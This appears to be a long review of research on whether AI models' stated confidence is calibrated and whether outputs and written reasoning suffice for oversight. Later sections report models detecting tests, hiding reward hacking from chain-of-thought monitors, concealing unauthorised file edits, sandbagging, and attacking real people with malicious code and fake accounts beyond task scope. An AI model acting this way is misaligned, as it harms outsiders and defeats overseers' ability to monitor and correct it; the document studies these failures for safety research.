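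## Whether stated confidence holds where safety needs it

A dangerous rule hidden in a network would do less harm if the network's confidence fell whenever the rule produced a wrong answer. Supporters of uncertainty estimates hope that it will, which distinguishes them from the other positions. Few people deny that calibrated confidence is useful on data like the training data, but there is disagreement about unfamiliar inputs, for which developers have no recorded outcomes to calibrate against.

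### Image classifiers on altered pictures

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on ordinary data and tested them on data increasingly different from it. They altered photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested networks that classify newsgroup messages and predict clicks on advertisements. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the difference grew, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

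Temperature scaling worked well on familiar pictures and slightly distorted ones, but its calibration error rose sharply with stronger distortion. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Developers set the temperature using familiar cases. For example, a network might be 90% confident and 90% accurate on clear pictures after scaling. If blur cut its accuracy to 50% but its confidence only to 75%, the clear pictures could not have revealed that 25-point gap.

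Ensembles did best on most of the tests, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. But Ovadia and colleagues also showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. With most methods, the networks still classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models and found that the newest designs, which had dropped the sliding filters of earlier image networks, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Guo and colleagues had suggested that networks become more overconfident as they become larger and more accurate. Distorting the images still harmed the newest designs' calibration, but more slowly, and under strong distortion the larger models in most families were better calibrated. A 300-fold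 increase in training pictures made almost no difference to calibration after temperature scaling, so the researchers suspect that the improvement came from the design.

This is good evidence that accurate models need not be overconfident. It is weaker evidence about wholly unfamiliar inputs, because the shifted pictures, which included drawings and sculptures, all showed kinds of object that the models had been trained to recognize. The tests included no case in which every available answer was wrong, as when a network that must choose among ten digits is shown a letter.

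### Three ways to get a confidence from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in B. Free text has no fixed list of answers, so the probabilities apply to wordings instead. If a model gives "30 September" a probability of 45% and "September 30th" 40%, it gives the date a combined probability of 85%, but neither wording reaches 50%.

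Training a text predictor to be an assistant also makes its token probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models' results on a standard multiple-choice test before and after this training. Their calibration errors were between 4% and 10% before it and between 11% and 42% after it in the usual chat format, although all six models became more accurate.

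Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a measure of this agreement, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. It is calculated by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten answers that give the same date in different words have a semantic entropy of 0 bits. If five give one date and five another, it is 1 bit.

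*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contains two examples that show when entropy across repeated answers can reveal errors. Asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers, so the method would have flagged the error. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so the entropy was at most 1 bit, although the right answer is 1. A model that always answered 2 would have an entropy of zero. Comparing samples reveals errors that vary between attempts but misses a mistake the model keeps repeating, just as comparing the members of an ensemble misses a mistake they all share.

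The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when a company gives users no access to token probabilities, but the stated confidence also depends on factors unrelated to the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The average stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the identical answer appeared as the user's. The difference was 27 points when models used phrases such as "very high" instead of percentages. Presenting every answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

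A model's stated confidence does not help when the model is wrong about the subject itself. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split answers into single claims and estimated a confidence for each. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calibration error was 0.006 on ordinary trivia but 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions. Cross-examining the model for contradictions reduced the second figure to 0.112, but the same technique left a small Mistral model with an error of 0.997, close to the worst possible. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that questions with false premises require outside evidence, such as a search, because the model's confidence comes from the same mistake as its answer.

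### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text, including facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth wrong.

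Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a wild guess therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined are graded this way, and developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores.

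A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is better than abstaining only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, so p > k / (1 + k)

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the grader therefore sets the penalty k = t / (1 − t). The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. The table shows the average score for answering at two levels of confidence.

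| Threshold t | Penalty k | Score if right 60% of the time | Score if right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | −39.00 | −4.00 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions and adding penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a few separate honesty tests would not outweigh the rest. This would remove the reward for bluffing, but it would not correct the model's estimate of p. A model that is 95% confident on an unfamiliar kind of question but right only 60% of the time would still answer at a threshold of 90%, and would lose an average of three points per question.

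Models have improved substantially on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that tests factual knowledge in several fields and penalizes wrong answers. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. At launch, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which lists results on the benchmark, ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67, and lists 79% of its answers as correct.

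If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 9%. If it had answered that 9% wrongly instead, it would have scored 79 − 21 = 58. Most of its lead over the 2025 models therefore comes from knowing more, and nine points come from abstaining. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure, so the index doesn't show how it would behave if a user needed it to be 99% sure.

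### Questions that have no answer

A model should abstain from answering some questions, however much it knows. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, and others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They created unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question from ordinary ones.

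In one study of 20 models, some abstained almost every time on a set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a medical dataset with missing information. Size hardly mattered, and the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters was about as good at abstaining as the one with 8 billion. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but reduced their abstentions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Several models invented the missing detail, and others expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models answered problems even when their internal states indicated that the problems were unsolvable.

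This fits the account of Kalai and colleagues, since training that rewards correct final answers gives no credit for pointing out that a question has none. Models abstained more often, without many needless refusals, when the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) described when to do so, so their lack of caution came partly from what developers had asked for. The finding about reasoning rests mainly on two open models from early 2025, and the replies were classified as abstentions or not by another language model, which agreed with people in 88% of cases. The finding shows that models can become more accurate without getting better at abstaining, but it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 behave.

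### Newer models and harder questions

Reasoning has had a better effect on models' stated confidence. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench in July 2026, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. The highest setting brought no further gain, with a score of 0.121. A model can state better probabilities and still answer questions it should decline, because the stated probability and the decision to answer are separate outputs.

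The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so it is useful to compare a model's score with that of a simple strategy. A model that is right in a share q of cases and states q every time scores q(1 − q). A better (lower) score requires higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

| | Share right | Score if confidence never varied | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 |
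| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 |

The two best models tied, but Opus 4.6 got more of its score from giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. The human tester did even better on this measure, but was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, would have scored much better if it had stated the same confidence every time. Five models, including Flash-Lite, scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and accurately stating 25% confidence.

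A quarter of the questions had answers a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The best models gave a confidence of about 25% on these and were right more often than that, so they erred on the safe side. But such questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable, whereas a driverless car in an unusual construction closure has no comparable sign that its training does not cover the situation.

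In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions that ranged from trivia to logical reasoning. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern occurs when confidence falls too little as questions get harder. If harder questions lower accuracy by 40 percentage points and confidence by only 20, overconfidence grows by 20 points. Unfamiliar cases are often hard, so a good average over a mixed test can hide overconfidence where an error would do the most harm.

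To vary only the difficulty of the question, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They compared the stated chances with the real probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real figure was 9.6%. Averaged over all four margins, the five reasoning models stated 53.5% against a real 54.2%, and the six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. The results show that a model can give accurate probabilities for a subject as well documented as human lifespans, but this may not hold for less familiar subjects.

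### Eighty-seven open conjectures

Unsolved mathematical problems are a better test, because their answers can't be in the training data. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked for conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, with the chance stated for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September 2026. The researchers removed 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or the statement was faulty. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and a proof checker confirmed the solutions.

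| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model settled nine open research problems in under three weeks, but its stated chances of success implied that it would settle almost 54. It gave an average chance of 61.7%, while its actual success rate was 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem to a simpler one for a full proof.

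The order of the stated chances was more informative than their size. The study measures how informative the order was with AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in Caruana's pneumonia study. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random numbers.

A mathematician with time for only some of the problems can use such a ranking. The 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% included four of the nine solutions, whereas 17 problems picked at random would have included about 1.8. Such triage depends only on the order of the problems, so it would work equally well if the model had divided every stated chance by ten.

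A safety threshold relies on the stated number itself. Suppose a company wants no more than a fifth of unsupervised tasks to fail, so it lets a model work unsupervised whenever the model states at least an 80% chance of success. Nine of the conjectures met that condition, and the model failed on six. The company could reinterpret "80 to 89%" as 37.5%, but it would then be relying on eight old cases and assuming that stated and real chances are related in the same way on new tasks. That assumption failed for temperature scaling when Ovadia and colleagues distorted their pictures.

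The way the problems were selected limits what the Princeton study can show. Suppose 1,000 conjectures each have a real chance of 10%, and a model states 5% for 900 of them and 55% for the other 100. Its average is exactly right, but a study of only the problems it rated above 50% would find severe overconfidence. The Princeton study contains no estimates below 50%, so it cannot show how far off the model is over all conjectures. This should not reassure a user who acts only on estimates above a high threshold, because that user makes the same selection. A more serious worry is that asking for a full list of 100 may have led the model to state at least 50% for problems it would otherwise have rated lower.

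The ranking is also less certain than the figure of 0.714 suggests. One argument solved two of the nine problems and another solved three, so the successes came from at most six separate ideas. The study also covers only one model and one branch of mathematics.

Developers can train models to state better probabilities, and some of the gain carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which also improved calibration on science questions and trivia. The paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models in some languages and tested them in others, and got an error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But one version of its method that had done well on familiar data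 did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent takes many steps, such as searching the web or editing files, before anyone can judge the result. Several different next steps may be acceptable, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that confidence in a single step has no clear meaning. It defines an agent's confidence at step t by whether the whole task will succeed:

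cₜ ≈ P(success | everything that has happened up to step t)

Small errors in an agent's confidence about each step can compound into a large error about the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed. An agent that is 99% confident in each step should expect to complete the task 82% of the time. If its actual success rate per step is 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time.

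Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the reviewer had more information. Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Both results are consistent with a bias towards the model's own answers.

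Safety also depends on when stated confidence becomes informative. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Early confidence barely predicted which tasks would fail, and confidence became informative only near the end. This pattern held for three ways of asking agents how confident they were. A late warning is good enough if the agent is producing a report that somebody reads before using it, but it comes too late if the agent has already done damage by sending emails or changing a database.

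An outside monitor may do better than the agent's own estimate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, fits a simple, readable model to signals from an agent's entire run. The model was better calibrated than strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. But such a monitor also learns from past runs, so it is also vulnerable to distribution shift.

### What result would settle the question

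For the models and tasks tested so far, stated confidence is often good enough for deciding what to check first, but too high to justify skipping checks. Better models may change that, and a fairly simple experiment could show whether they have.

Developers would first fix the model, any correction to its confidence, and a threshold, say 99%. People outside the company would then choose several kinds of unfamiliar case without telling the developers. They would record the model's confidence in each case before anyone checked its answer. If the model made no errors in about 300 varied cases of one kind where its confidence was above the threshold, the rule of three would show that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong for that kind of case. The car at the intersection, which should brake at a 0.1% chance of a turn, would need about 3,000 error-free cases. The model's confidence would also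 have to exceed the threshold in a useful share of cases, because a model that always abstains makes no errors.

Failure on one kind of shift would show that the threshold does not protect users there, even if the average result across other kinds were good. Success would be less conclusive because the next shift could be different. But if a model passed on one unannounced kind after another, abstaining correspondingly more as its accuracy fell, sceptics would have to explain why the next kind should be an exception. The conjecture study comes closest to this design, and it had nine cases above 80% and one at 90%.

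## Whether outputs and written reasoning are enough, or the inside must be read

Most language models now write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and people or another model can read it for signs of trouble. In 2017 no such record existed, and the choice was mainly between testing a network and examining its internals. Reading the chain of thought takes much less work than reverse-engineering a network, so the case for testing is stronger than it was then, provided that the text reflects what the model is doing.

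The case for relying on outputs has also become weaker. An image classifier gives the same output for the same picture whether a tester or a customer supplies it. A language model also processes instructions, file names and earlier messages, any of which may indicate a test, and it may act differently as a result. Until regulators exposed it in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training that rewards a language model for good behaviour in situations that look like tests could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

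Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those, and b its rate in all other situations. Then

rate seen in testing = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of cases, and users would see it in 10%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely.

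By 2025, models were fairly good at telling tests from real use. That year, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use 83% of the time. The human comparison group did so 92% of the time.

### How much of the reasoning reaches the page

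Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. It did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

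The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models had not left out the hint simply for brevity. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that gave wrong answers full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The result shows that a chain of thought is an incomplete list of what influenced an answer. The result is weaker evidence about complicated plans, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform before it produces the next token, so a longer calculation has to pass through the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found later in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning,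 models struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor.

Written reasoning can also reveal much more than actions do. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it could see only the actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve a benchmark. One agent's written reasoning was enough to show, without a probe, that it had registered the limit and gone past it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote that reasoning in *Behind the Curtain*: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

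In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and more than 40 co-authors, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". They expected several developments to threaten it: training that rewards only results might make the written reasoning drift from ordinary language, developers might train the reasoning itself to look good, and new model designs might do more of their reasoning in activations. They asked developers to measure how monitorable each model is and to consider the result when deciding whether to release it.

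### When training changes the text

Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating. At first the model cheated less, but with enough training it went on cheating and stopped mentioning it.

In October 2026 Google reported that this had happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the text of a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

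If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall by about 10% and concluded that the penalty was working, even though the unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled.

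This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

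Such accidents have happened at more than one company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The effect may have been small, since access to the text does not mean that the code penalised it. Still, outsiders cannot assume that training matched a company's policy of leaving the reasoning alone.

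A model's ability to control its written reasoning also matters, because a model that can shape the text on request could shape it for other reasons. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

### Whether newer models are harder to monitor

The evidence up to the end of 2025 was fairly encouraging. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made monitoring materially worse.

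Findings from 2026 give less reason to think that outputs and written reasoning are enough. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview reasoned internally in one training episode about how to hide its actions from the grader and wrote none of this down, so only internal evidence could have revealed it. The episode shows that such unwritten reasoning is possible, but not that it is common in the released model, because Anthropic found nearly all of the severe incidents in earlier versions.

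OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may, by design, do more of its reasoning outside the text. Press reports relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describe a technique called recurrent depth. Networks of this type generally pass their activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, so they can take more reasoning steps without writing them down. Korbak and his co-authors had feared this development, among others. Measurements are needed to determine how much it reduces what a monitor can learn from Astra's text.

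Anthropic also analysed an earlier incident involving its own models and concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified it. The written reasoning in such a case may be faithful, but the monitor will raise no alarm if it accepts the bad argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

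### An attack on a real developer

The most closely studied case of such reasoning comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a security exercise 122 times, using several models, with the goal of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

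In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no real harm.

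Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often customers would encounter such behaviour. However, the underlying model is not experimental. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which went on general release, as two configurations of the same model.

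Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In August AISI was still unsure how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (AISI's report, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Clearer information should prevent a repetition if the model had reasonably mistaken the situation for a fictional test, but not if it would have gone ahead anyway.

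Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added evidence.

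With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not generated a statement that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit order changed the model's behavior much more than the facts about harm, which had almost no effect.

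Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this kind of gap between their answers and their actions. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

A developer who relied on a model's answers about what it would be wrong to do, or on the reasons it gave, would have been badly misled here. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to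 proceed, so the researchers call this "motivated reasoning". The people who compiled the list knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made them less likely to notice poor arguments that the maintainer was real, but honest confusion would be unlikely to produce errors that so consistently favoured the attack.

### Newer models and the recognition of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

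| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main written reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
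| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two rows are a good reason to read the reasoning as well as count actions. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, so it might attack if doing so were easier.

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot separate the effect of better training from that of better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The later models raised the possibility much more often.

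Recognition would have to be nearly universal to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that Opus 5 attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. To bring the attack rate down from 60% to 1%, it would have to recognise more than 98% of the exercises. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out from the text, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. A partial explanation is more plausible. If training had cut the attack rate in unrecognised tests to 10%, recognition in 90% of exercises would account for the rest of the drop.

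OpenAI's models raise the reverse problem. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. The results were in fact fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. This is little reassurance, because in the Mythos 5 incident the model wrote the same sort of thing about a real person. OpenAI has also found such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of models, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

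### What internal evidence has added

AISI's investigation used written reasoning and answers to questions, not activations. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify, but say they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought. The text leaves open whether the network represented the maintainer as a real person when it wrote that he was simulated, and activations could provide evidence about this. Asking the model is a poor substitute because the question changes the situation. A probe could check without asking, although it could not show that the attack depended on how the network represented him.

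Researchers have had some success measuring test recognition inside models. In 2025 Jord Nguyen and colleagues used probes trained on an open model, Llama 3.3, to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. Anthropic's researchers went further that autumn with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. They suppressed the internal representations linked to such suspicions and reran the tests. Misbehaviour increased somewhat, but generally stayed no higher than in earlier models.

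That experiment indicates that recognising the test explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good results, but that much of the improvement was real. Neither outputs nor written reasoning could have shown this. Repeating the experiment on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 would directly address the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. The result would not be conclusive, because suppressing a representation may leave other signs of a test in place, or disturb the model in ways that cause misbehaviour for unrelated reasons.

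Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file it should not have had access to, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Researchers found active representations for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" inside the model. A tool that translates activations into sentences labelled the tidying a "cleanup to avoid detection". The record of the model's actions already showed the forbidden edit, but the internal evidence bore on its intentions and contradicted the innocent explanation. However, the tool is itself a trained model, and its sentences, like any other post hoc explanation, can be plausible but false.

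### Games with a known answer

In real incidents nobody knows the correct diagnosis for certain, so researchers have also staged audits of models with planted faults. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in March 2025. They taught a model about features that reward models (the models that score answers in training) wrongly favour, such as chocolate in recipes of every kind, and then trained it to pursue those features. The model did not admit this objective when asked. Four teams who had not been told the objective then had three days to find it.

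Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the game cannot show how much of the advantage came from examining the inside of the network, although the result is often taken as a victory for interpretability. The data contained documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit, and a search for suspicious documents could reveal a great deal without examining any activations. The game is still good evidence that auditors need more than chat access to the model.

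Later games separate the two better and are less favourable to internal methods. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not confess to, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and examined the answers. Some internal tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so the way it used them may explain part of their weakness.

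In 2025, AISI ran an auditing game in which some models deliberately did badly on capability tests. The auditors could not reliably distinguish these models from ones that were simply weak. Methods that used only outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising, but they raised false alarms.

Researchers planted all of these faults, usually through a short period of extra training. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may leave different traces inside a network and could be easier or harder to find.

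### False alarms and missing labels

Even an accurate probe can be hard to use when the behaviour is rare. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 to detect deception. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers in their tests. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probes would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive answer they caught. The researchers considered the probes' performance too weak for a robust defence.

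A company can reduce the burden of checking flagged answers by having a second system check them. If that system is a language model reading the same transcript, it may accept the bad argument that misled the first monitor. The volume of text is already a problem. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

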